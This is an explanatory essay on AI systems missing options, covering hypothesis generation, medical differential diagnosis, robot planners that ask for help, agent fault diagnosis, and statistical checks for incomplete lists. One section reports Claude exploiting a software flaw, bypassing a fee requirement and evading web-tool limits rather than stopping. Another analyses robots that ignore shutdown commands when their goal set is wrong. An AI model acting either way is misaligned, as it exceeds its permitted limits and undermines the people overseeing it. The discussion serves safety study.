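When at least one model predicted no effect, the authors had also predicted no effect about 4% of the time, five times their usual rate. The question evidently contained some hint of these cases, but few models used it.

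The 90.6% figure is the rate at which the models missed a hypothesis that experts took seriously, whether or not it was true. The authors may also have had preliminary results. And each model could write only as many hypotheses as the authors had stated, so a longer list might have included some of the missed predictions of no effect.

Giving models the paper's introduction or access to web search did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because journals prefer positive findings and scientists often don't publish failed experiments. Some of what a generator needs to know may therefore be missing from the literature. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment that supports this idea, in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failed reactions was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

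Bao and colleagues' other main result was that hypotheses from the seven reasoning models were as diverse as the authors' own, while those from the 19 other models were more alike. The researchers measured diversity by converting each hypothesis into a vector that represents its meaning and calculating how widely the vectors spread. Both results can hold because a set of hypotheses can cover many topics and mechanisms and still always predict that something happens. A diversity score would therefore not reveal that a whole category was missing.

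The study also gives reason to doubt the AI judges in tournaments. When language models compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the authors' preferences only 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. Human reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another 61% of the time, so the task is hard for people too. But the models also favoured AI-written hypotheses when scoring novelty. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' hypotheses 4.36. An AI judge may therefore underrate an idea that a scientist adds to a tournament.

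### Asking several companies' models

A natural remedy is to ask models from different companies. Bisht and colleagues tested this in their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, published in May 2026. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses to extend the work. Each model answered ten times per paper.

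On the materials papers, the average similarity between answers was 0.72 when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different providers. For biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. The researchers also estimated the effective number of distinct hypotheses, which is close to one for ten near-copies and ten for ten unrelated ideas. For materials, this number was 2.9 for ten answers from one model and 3.6 for one answer from each of ten models. For biology, it was 2.6 and 3.1.

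Switching models therefore helped somewhat, but ten models were far from being ten independent sources. Bisht and colleagues attribute this similarity to the later stages of training, when developers adjust models towards answers that human raters prefer. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, because models trained on the same literature might converge anyway.

It also compared models only with one another. All the answers about a paper concern the same subject, so some similarity is unavoidable, and ten scientists who had read the same paper might not have done much better than 3.6. Bao and colleagues did compare models with people, and their result for reasoning models is more encouraging. Neither study measured coverage directly, because how much hypotheses differ doesn't determine whether they include the true one.

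### Differential diagnosis

In medicine, a differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors use it to decide which tests to order, so a doctor who hasn't considered thyroid disease may never order the blood test that would reveal it.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases that run from the first symptoms to treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time and failed on more than 80% of differential diagnoses. The study words the second figure slightly more cautiously, as "often exceeding 0.80". Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that models are good at naming a disease once they have the evidence and very bad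 at listing the possibilities beforehand.

The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. The questions ask for all the answers that apply, and a model failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, whereas a final diagnosis usually requires only one correct choice. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would fail about 80% of such questions (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

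The difference is much smaller on the study's other measure, average accuracy. In a statistical model of the results, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnoses than on final diagnoses. Many of the failed answers must therefore have been mostly right.

Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their failure rate can't establish this, because a model failed whether it added one unlikely disease or left out the most dangerous one. The researchers also switched off reasoning where a model had a setting for it, disabled web search and did not test any doctors. The study does show that the early list of possible diagnoses is the weakest part of the models' work. Hirosawa and colleagues' figure of 86.7% for GPT-4 is more useful for measuring coverage, since it ignores wrong diagnoses on the list.

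### What AI has found that people had not

AI systems have also filled gaps in human lists. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) recounts the work of Adam, a robot laboratory he helped build in the 2000s. Adam wrote hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised its probabilities. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

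Language models can search a much wider range of ideas. Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. Robin read roughly 400 papers on the subject, and it chose this family of drugs partly because one of them described the effect of a related compound on human eye cells. A specialist could have made the connection, but apparently none had. In cases like this, the system's advantage may be how much it can read.

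Co-Scientist's successes are similar. Gottweis and colleagues asked it for leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, and experts chose three of its suggestions to test. One, KIRA6, slowed the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the dose needed to slow non-cancerous cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive to KIRA6 than the non-cancerous cells were, and the other two drugs had little effect.

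In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread between bacterial species. They had already found the answer but not published it. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA uses the tails of different bacterial viruses to enter new hosts, which matched their finding.

That list contained the correct hypothesis, and the tournament ranked it first. But this is one list, and the researchers knew the answer when they chose the question. Such successes prove that a generator can produce new or unpublished ideas, but they can't show how often it fails to, because when no one proposes a hypothesis, there is no failed experiment to count.

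### Why a proof is safer than an explanation

Decades of work had reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, to about n^2.37, and many researchers expected the limit to be n². In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean, and outside researchers have re-proved that about n^2.25 steps are enough.

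A missing option can't undermine either half of the result. The first half is a method that needs only about n^2.25 steps, and it works whether or not anyone has considered other methods. The second half is a proof that no method can do fundamentally better. A proof of this kind doesn't require a complete list of alternatives, because it applies to every possible method, including those nobody has imagined.

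An AI system searching for a proof can still try a hundred approaches and miss the one that works, but then it has no proof, and the question stays open. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their doubts about autonomous AI scientists because a proof assistant either accepts a proof or reports an error within seconds.

A hypothesis can fit every observation and still be false, whereas a correct proof establishes that a theorem is true. In the larger HypoSpace task, for example, an exact checking program accepts all 160 causal graphs, although only one of them can be the graph that produced the data.

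Laboratory results fall between the two. The finding that ripasudil helped cells engulf debris in a dish would stand even if better drugs were missing from Robin's list. But a missing alternative could undermine an explanation of why such drugs work. In cells treated with the related compound, the researchers found a threefold rise in the activity of a gene that helps to remove fats, which could be part of the explanation. They had not tested whether other ways of making cells engulf more debris would also raise it. If they would, the rise may be a result of the engulfing rather than a specific effect of the drug.

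Further experiments can rule out explanations. In the yeast example, the number of rules that fitted the data shrank as the researchers added observations, and the largest drop came from one pair of genes whose joint deletion killed the cell. But in most of science nobody can count the explanations that remain. Experiments are also slow. Bisht and colleagues note that making a new battery material can take months, so a laboratory may test only the first few entries on a ranked list. An explanation missing from the list has little chance of being tested.

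## Missing actions and missing goals in agents

A robot or software agent can act on an incomplete list of options within seconds, and it usually reports what it did but not the other options it considered. The missing option may be the cautious one, such as stopping or asking someone.

### A robot that asks before it acts

The clearest early design for this problem is KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues describe in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). In their main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave. There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the metal one could start a fire. KnowNo works like this:

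1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four different actions.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model answers the result as a multiple-choice question, and the program records the probability of each letter.
4. Every option whose probability reaches a threshold goes into a set. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, using 400 scenarios with known right answers.
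5. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person and asks them to choose.

Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48, the metal bowl 0.40 and the other three options 0.04 each. With a threshold of 0.30, both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one the person means. With a threshold of 0.45, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot acts without asking. The user sets the threshold indirectly by choosing a target success rate. A higher target lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

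In one hardware test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which it only partly knew. With a target of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of 50 trials, while always taking the model's most probable option completed 38%. Much of KnowNo's success depended on the person, though, because it asked for help in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the individual steps. A simpler method, which added up the model's probabilities until they reached a cut-off, completed 72% but asked for help in every trial.

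KnowNo's target in the kitchen was 85%. It chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot's movements worked about 86% of the time. Without help, the completion rate was 51%.

### When the fifth option is right

KnowNo guarantees that the share of new tasks it completes will be at least the target. (More exactly, the guarantee holds with 99% probability over the choice of the 400 scenarios.) The calculation treats "an option not listed here" as an answer like any other. Suppose the person means a glass bowl, and none of the four actions mentions it. What happens next depends on which options pass:

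- If the fifth option passes along with at least one other, the robot asks for help and the person supplies the missing action.
- If only one wrong action passes, the robot carries it out.
- If several wrong actions pass without the fifth option, the robot asks, and the person stops it because none of them is right. This counts as a failure too, but nothing catches fire.
- If only the fifth option passes, the set contains the right answer, so the proof counts this as a success. But the published algorithm carries out any option that passes alone, and here there is no action to carry out. The obvious repair is to ask for help.

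Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average. If the list lacks a right action in 10% of scenarios, a robot with an 85% success target could fail in all of them and still meet the target.

The fifth option's probability can also reflect a model's bias toward certain letters rather than doubt about the list. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, the model favoured the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled. KnowNo still met its target, but it had to ask for help in 86% of the kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

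The guarantee depends on four assumptions. One is that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses, which it sometimes failed to do in the kitchen. Another is that new scenarios come from the same source as the 400 used for calibration. Ren and colleagues generated their scenarios from fixed lists of objects and instructions, and one simulated setting always had three blocks and three bowls. In a real kitchen, people bring in new objects and make new requests, so the share of scenarios with no right action on the list could rise without changing the threshold.

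The person must also give truthful and correct help. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) notes that KnowNo doesn't account for how easy its questions are to answer. Someone offered a choice between two bowls might pick one even if neither is right, much as people who saw a short fault tree overlooked its missing branches.

Finally, the text must describe everything relevant in the scene. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the instruction no longer looks ambiguous. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers never put them in the same scene. That was reasonable for a test of planning, but it excluded one way the right action could be lost before the language model started.

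Longer tasks give an agent more chances to leave something out. If the list of options at each step includes the right action 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all ten lists in a ten-step task will include their right actions only about 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each one by the lowest probability the model gives to a right action at any step.

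### Later robot planners

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) have the language model score a list of every permitted combination of a skill and an object, such as picking up the key, so it doesn't need to generate options. They also train the model to leave fewer options above the threshold, so that the robot asks for help less often. The training penalises extra options only when the right action is already in the set, since leaving out the right action would be worse than including extra ones.

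A fixed list works well when the designers know every skill and object the robot will need, but it doesn't help when a task requires a skill they left out. The planner has no "none of the above" option, so a person has to notice that every action in the set is wrong and stop the robot.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) keeps the "none of the above" option but drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Its system samples several possible movements and predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the world. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, then chooses among descriptions of those outcomes and "none of the above".

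If one movement passes the threshold, the robot performs it. If more than one option passes, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, a person takes over, because answering a question can't help a robot that doesn't know how to fit a block into a hole. The robot then uses the intervention to improve its skills. But if the world model wrongly predicts that a movement will work, the movement may pass even though every sampled movement would fail.

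A system can also give a model the option not to act and then remove it. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that watches a person work and helps without being asked. The instructions tell the model to wait if more than one move is plausible, and they count "no action is possible" as a correct conclusion.

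To prevent overthinking, however, the program interrupts the model once its reasoning has settled on the same object three times in a row. It then tells the model that it has already decided to pick up that object and should only complete the plan. The model can no longer choose to wait, even if a little more reasoning would have shown that the object didn't fit. Early stopping is probably harmless when some object does fit, as in all three tasks in the main evaluation, but it is riskier when none does. Someone who audited only the opening instructions would wrongly conclude that the robot could always choose to wait.

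### Agents that settle on the first diagnosis

Software agents often have to diagnose a failure before they can repair it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on faults in two cloud computing systems. The models read alerts from the monitoring software and listed three possible faults, giving the location and type of each.

In the first system, the best model listed the right fault in 36% of cases, and in the second system, the best model did so in about 9%. Random guessing would have done so in 6% and 0.4%. The model that reached 36% ranked the right fault first in 31% of all cases, so it usually ranked the right fault first when it listed it. It ranked a wrong fault first in 69 of every 100 cases, and in 64 of those the right fault wasn't on the list. In the second system, the right fault was missing from the list in about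 95% of the best model's errors. Better scoring of the listed faults would therefore have corrected very few errors.

The first system had only ten possible locations and five types of fault, which makes 50 combinations. Each model could have written any of them, so the right fault was missing because the models didn't propose it.

Letting the models investigate with tools helped little. In the first system, the best result was 35% with step-by-step investigation and 30% when the model planned the investigation first. In the second system, step-by-step investigation raised the best result from about 7% to 9%.

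Removing traces, which record which parts of a system call which others, often improved accuracy, by up to about 7 percentage points. Riddell and colleagues found that models given traces focused on these calls and ignored other connections, such as which machine each part runs on. The traces were also long and noisy, so distraction may explain some of the difference. But evidence about one kind of cause can evidently keep a model from proposing another kind.

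The researchers also had GPT-5 label reasoning failures in 3,073 of the runs. Runs labelled as settling too early on a single hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives were at least 45% less likely to be correct than runs without that label. Two of the researchers checked 30 labelled runs and agreed closely. This association doesn't show that early commitment caused the wrong answers, because a confusing case could cause both. The models are also older and smaller than today's best, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

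Early commitment is hard to detect afterwards. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that searches a coding agent's failed run for the earliest decisive mistake. When the mistake was in the first fifth of the run, the tool found it only 19% to 26% of the time, compared with 54% to 57% for mistakes near the middle. Some agents had misunderstood the problem before they changed any code. Their later steps followed from that misunderstanding, so the run had no visible turning point. A human reviewer who reads the steps in order may have the same difficulty.

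*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) cites a study in which most failures of command-line coding agents came from errors such as acting on false premises. Such an error doesn't always mean that the right diagnosis was missing, because the agent may have considered it and rejected it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that most failed runs still located the file with the bug, and that the trouble began at a finer level, such as the choice of function. Whether an option is missing therefore depends on how finely one describes the options, since an agent can have the right file on its list and still lack the right explanation of the bug.

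One response is to develop several diagnoses separately before comparing them. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for heavy-vehicle software in which several agents investigate the same failure in separate sessions, using different methods. One agent has a looser brief, to look for causes that the more structured methods can miss. The system then counts agreement between the agents as support for a hypothesis. Separate sessions should keep one agent's first idea from influencing the others, but counting agreement favours the explanation that all of them are most likely to produce. If the agents run on the same model, this could lower the ranking of an unusual but correct diagnosis.

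Research agents can also commit early by design, as Robin did when it settled on one disease mechanism before looking for drugs.

### Never considered, or considered and rejected?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

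Claude's actions alone can't establish whether it thought of stopping. For example, two agents might need data behind a paywall. The first lists three ways around the paywall and doesn't consider reporting that the data is unavailable. The second considers reporting it but gives that option a low score. If both then get around the paywall in the same way, the records of their actions are identical.

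The same division that separates coverage from ranking applies here:

$$P(\text{agent stops})=P(\text{stopping is on the list})\times P(\text{agent chooses it}\mid\text{it is on the list})$$

An agent that stops in 5% of such cases may consider stopping only 5% of the time and choose it whenever it does, or it may consider stopping every time and rarely choose it. Anything in between is also possible. Reminding the agent that stopping is allowed could largely solve the problem in the first case. In the second, the agent already considers stopping, so its developers would need to change how it weighs finishing the task against respecting the limit.

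A simple experiment is to run the task again and mention stopping as an option. If the agent still stops only 5% of the time, failing to generate that option was probably not the main cause. If the rate rises to 80%, the result is harder to interpret, because mentioning the option also suggests that the user would accept it. An agent that had already considered stopping might now score it higher.

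Claude's written reasoning can similarly show that it considered stopping, for example if it raised the option and then argued against it. But reasoning that doesn't mention stopping doesn't show that Claude missed the option, because it may have considered stopping without writing that down.

According to a Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks that stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly could have prevented some of the failures. That is plausible on either account, since clear limits could lead the agent to generate stopping as an option or to score it higher. The summary adds that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that catch unwanted actions.

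### When the right goal is missing

In the examples so far, the agent knew roughly what people wanted but lacked the right action or diagnosis. An agent can also lack the right goal, which matters for an influential argument that a robot will let people switch it off if it is uncertain about what they want.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) set out the argument in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. It doesn't know $U$, the value of the action to that person, and switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$ to the robot, and

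$$E[\max(U,0)]\ge\max(E[U],0)$$

so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Suppose a household robot is about to clear a desk by throwing away the papers on it. It believes there is a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting is worth 7, because the owner will stop the robot in the bad case. If the robot were certain of the value, it would gain nothing by waiting, and if the owner made mistakes, waiting could even cost something.

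The inequality uses the robot's own beliefs about $U$, and those beliefs can leave out the truth. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) studies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a setting in which a robot tries to serve a person's goal while learning what it is. He constructs cases in which an error in the robot's programmed set of reward functions removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command.

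A variation on the desk example shows how. The robot now thinks the owner is equally likely to want a clean room, which would make clearing the desk worth 10, or more space to work, which would make it worth 4. But the papers include a signed contract, and throwing it away would be worth −50. Neither of the robot's listed goals allows for papers that the owner wants to keep. The robot also believes that people sometimes press the off switch by mistake, 5% of the time if they want a clean room and 10% of the time if they want space.

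The robot values acting at 7 and waiting at 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.90 × 4 = 6.55, so it prefers to act. If the owner manages to press the switch anyway, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the clean-room goal to one third and raises that of the more-space goal to two thirds. Acting is then still worth 6. Further presses shift belief towards the more-space goal, but they can never bring the value of acting below 4. As in Berk's result, belief ends up on the listed hypotheses that fit least badly. Throwing the papers away is the better choice under both hypotheses here, so the robot has no reason to stop, even though it is uncertain about its goal and learns from every press.

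Adding a catch-all goal can make the robot defer again. Suppose the robot gives an unlisted goal a probability of 1%, and under that goal the action is worth −50 and the owner always presses the switch. Waiting is now worth 6.48 and acting 6.43, so the robot waits. After one press, the unlisted goal has a probability of 12% and acting is worth −0.65, so the robot stops. But if the designers had guessed −20 instead of −50, acting would be worth 6.73 and the robot would again ignore the switch. The designers have to estimate how bad an action could be for reasons they haven't thought of, which is the same problem as giving a likelihood to an unknown disease.

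Carey therefore argues for systems that obey shutdown commands even if their list of goals is wrong, relying on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works. This resembles an independent check, since the command would work whatever the robot believes about the owner's goals. He also discusses why simple ways of building this guarantee into a robot that learns people's values have problems.

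In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. If the desk robot's list of goals were complete, it would be right to ignore an accidental press. But Milli and colleagues also find that a robot performs worse when its model leaves out features people care about, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience.

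Milli and colleagues also consider how a robot could detect that its model is wrong, and early disobedience is a useful clue. After a single order, the robot has little other evidence about the person, so at least one goal on a good list should normally make the order look sensible. The desk robot fails this test at the first press, because stopping is the best choice under neither of its goals. A truly accidental press would also make a robot fail the test, but pausing to check does less harm than losing the contract.

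### Corrections that no listed goal explains

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, address the same problem for robot arms that people correct by pushing them. Ordinary methods work out which listed goal best explains a push, without asking whether any of them explains it. Bobu and colleagues use a standard model of human choices, in which the probability of a correction $c$ under a goal $g$ is

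$$P(c\mid g,\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta v_g(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta v_g(c')}}$$

where $v_g(c)$ measures how well the correction serves the goal. This is softmax again, with an added setting $\beta$ for how closely people's corrections follow the listed goals. When $\beta$ is high, people nearly always choose the best correction for their goal. When it is 0, every correction is equally likely whatever the goal, so a push carries no information about which goal is right. Instead of fixing $\beta$ in advance, the robot estimates it from the corrections.

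Suppose an arm is carrying a cup and has two equally likely goals, to stay close to the table and to stay away from a laptop. The owner pushes it away from a vase, which isn't part of either goal. The robot recognises three possible pushes, with these values:

| Push | Goal: stay close to the table | Goal: avoid the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 2 | 0 |
| Away from the laptop | 0 | 2 |
| Away from the vase | 0 | 1 |

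The push away from the vase also moves the arm slightly away from the laptop, so it has some value under the laptop goal. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, the push has a probability of 0.0025 under the table goal and 0.047 under the laptop goal. Both are tiny, but the second is about 19 times the first, so the robot then assigns a 95% probability to the owner being worried about the laptop.

If the robot can also consider $\beta=0$, that setting gives the push a probability of one third under both goals. This is about 13 times the average probability at $\beta=3$, so the lower setting explains the push much better. Since neither goal explains the push well, the robot leaves their probabilities close to 50% each. It can still learn from corrections that one of its goals explains well. For example, the laptop goal at $\beta=3$ gives a push directly away from the laptop a probability of 0.95, so that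 push would make the robot favor the laptop goal.

In a study with a real robot arm, Bobu and colleagues found that this method reduced unintended learning. Their later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning From Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), extended the method to demonstrations, in which people show the robot how to do a whole task.

The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't show it what to learn instead. A low $\beta$ may mean that the owner cares about something unlisted, such as the vase, or that they bumped into the arm. The robot should find out about the vase but can ignore the bump.

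Combining the method with the off-switch game could also make a robot less willing to stop just when its list of goals has failed. In that game, the robot has less reason to defer to a person whose choices look random, and it might take a low $\beta$ to mean that its owner is unreliable. It would be safer to treat a low $\beta$ as a reason to pause and ask, as KnowNo does with an uncertain set of actions. The owner could then mention the vase, although the robot would need a way to add it to its goals.

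## How a reviewer can tell that a list is incomplete

When a person pushes a robot arm in a way that none of the goals on its list explains, the robot can detect that the list is incomplete, even if it can't tell what the person wants. A reviewer can similarly look for evidence that nothing on a model's list of diagnoses or causes explains well. They can also compare the list with one from an independent source, and measure how often the same system's past lists contained the right answer.

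### Evidence that no listed option explains

In the earlier example of a patient with an underactive thyroid, the system listed depression, anaemia and sleep apnoea, none of which usually causes a slow pulse. A doctor who asks which diagnosis explains each finding can tell that the list is incomplete without having thought of the thyroid.

Statisticians have a numerical version of this test, the posterior predictive check. Suppose a web service failed 24 times in one day, and a software agent lists two possible causes, a faulty network card and a memory error. Either would make the service fail at random times, about once an hour. The check works like this:

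1. Pick one of the listed causes at random, in proportion to its probability after the evidence.
2. Use it to simulate a day of failures.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Choose a summary of the data, such as the number of failures in the worst hour, and calculate how often the simulated days are at least as extreme as the real one.

In symbols, the result is

$$p=P\big(T(\tilde y)\ge T(y)\mid y\big)$$

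where $y$ is the real data, $\tilde y$ is simulated data and $T$ is the summary. Say that eight of the 24 failures came between 2 and 3 a.m. If failures happen at random times, an hour that bad turns up on only about one simulated day in 4,000. Like the test that a fair coin fails with 80 heads in 100 tosses, this one needs no rival hypothesis, so both listed causes can fail it together.

The result depends heavily on the summary. The day's total would have revealed no problem, because the agent estimated the rate of one failure an hour from that same day, so the simulated days average 24 failures automatically. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that there is no general way to choose which checks to run. It recommends comparing subgroups of the data, especially groupings that the model leaves out, which here include the hour of the day. *CriticAL* (2024) uses language models to automate this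 kind of criticism. But a list of checks can also be incomplete, and a model that omitted scheduled jobs as a cause may not check the time of day.

Fitting and testing a hypothesis on the same data also makes the test too lenient. One symptom, according to *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks* (2024), is that $p$-values bunch around 0.5. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) tests the fitted model on new data instead. A reviewer could hold back one day's log from the language model, have it write down what each cause on its list predicts for that day, and then compare the predictions with the log.

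A failed check doesn't prove that an option is missing. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the calculation may be wrong instead, and the check can't distinguish the two. The patient's slow pulse might come from a blood-pressure drug, in which case depression could still be the right diagnosis.

Odd findings also occur by chance. Suppose each patient's notes contain 20 independent findings, each with a 4% chance of looking as odd as the slow pulse. At least one will look that odd in 56% of patients, even if every list contains the right diagnosis. The slow pulse deserves more attention because the patient also always feels cold, which depression doesn't explain either.

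Passing a check is weaker evidence that a list is complete than failing is that it's incomplete. Suppose the agent adds a backup that runs at 2 a.m. to its list. The list now passes because the backup explains the failures in that hour. But an unlisted job that compresses old logs also starts at 2 a.m. If the two jobs predict exactly the same failures, no summary of the existing data can reveal the omission, and neither can data from more nights on the same schedule. Moving the backup to 4 a.m. would help, because the reviewer could see whether the failures move with it.

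Vague hypotheses also pass a test of fit easily, since "some kind of software fault" is compatible with almost any pattern. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, notes that a method that puts all its probability on the single best-fitting value might pass such a test perfectly. A good fit therefore doesn't justify high confidence in the option that fits.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

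A reviewer can estimate how many valid options two lists both missed by using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose $N$ options fit the evidence. One generator lists each of them with probability $p_1$ and another with probability $p_2$, independently. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of valid options on the two lists, and $m$ the number on both. As Briand, El Emam and Freimut explain in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, the averages are

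$$E[n_1]=Np_1,\qquad E[n_2]=Np_2,\qquad E[m]=Np_1p_2$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves $N$, which suggests the estimate

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

If the lists contain 8 and 6 valid options and share 4, the estimate is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The reasoning is that the second list caught half of the first list's options, so it probably caught half of all the valid options, and 6 is half of 12. Between them, the lists contain 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different options, so about two are missing from both. (The resulting share, 10/12 or 83%, equals coverage only if all 12 options are equally likely to be true.)

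Lists this short give a very rough estimate. With three shared options instead of four, the estimate would be 16, and with five it would be 9.6. Chapman's version, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1)-1$, gives 11.6 for the original lists and still works when two lists share no options.

The larger problem is that two generators may miss the same options. If the first list has 8 options and the second has 6, all of them also on the first, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 6 = 8. The lists already contain 8 different options, so nothing appears to be missing. The estimate would still be 8 if there were another 20 options that neither generator could produce.

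Blind spots don't have to be absolute to cause this error. If both generators list option $j$ with probability $p_j$, the estimate tends towards

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j p_j\right)^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}\le N$$

with equality only when every option is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 10 easy options, which each generator lists 80% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which each lists 10% of the time. The sums are 9 and 6.5, so the estimate is about 12.5. Two lists would contain about 11.5 different options on average. A reviewer would conclude that one option was missing when the true number was between eight and nine.

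Other errors make the estimate too high. If one list says "depression" and the other says "major depressive disorder", a reviewer who counts them as different finds too little overlap. Invalid options also raise the estimate. If two of the eight options on the first list don't fit the evidence and aren't on the second list, the correct calculation is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, not 12.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*. They compared a text search with a complete index to estimate how often the parts of an AI-written proof of about 175,000 files use one another. Only 81.8% of the search's matches were real, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number, which matches the algebra (1/0.818 ≈ 1.22).

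The paper describes an earlier study by the same group that shows why the second list must not avoid items on the first. The study counted citations in mathematics textbooks by label and by name. Textbook authors need only one of the two, so a citation found one way was less likely to be found the other way, which inflated the estimated total. A reviewer who shows a second model the first list and asks what is missing creates the same problem. The request may produce useful suggestions, but the overlap between the lists can't then be used to estimate how many options are missing.

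### The method's record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain in a program or document, with each inspector's findings serving as one list. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared such estimates with the known numbers of defects in eight requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected.

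The estimates were generally too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it encourages people to stop looking. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was satisfactory. With four or five, the best versions had a median error of 5% to 16%, though some versions occasionally gave extreme overestimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and attributed them to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet.

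Briand and colleagues recommended a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form is

$$\hat N=D+\frac{k-1}{k}f_1$$

where $k$ is the number of lists, $D$ is the number of different items on them and $f_1$ is the number that appear on only one list. Like the Good–Turing estimate, it treats items seen once as a sign of others not yet seen. If five lists contain 10 different valid options and four of these appear only once, the estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2. A review of ten years of research, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations also favoured the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience of using the method in practice.

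The method probably works less well as a check on language models than these results suggest. The NASA inspectors were different people reading independently, whereas two models may have learned from much the same text.

### How independent are two models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantial and higher between more accurate models. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern continues, better models will be less useful as independent sources.

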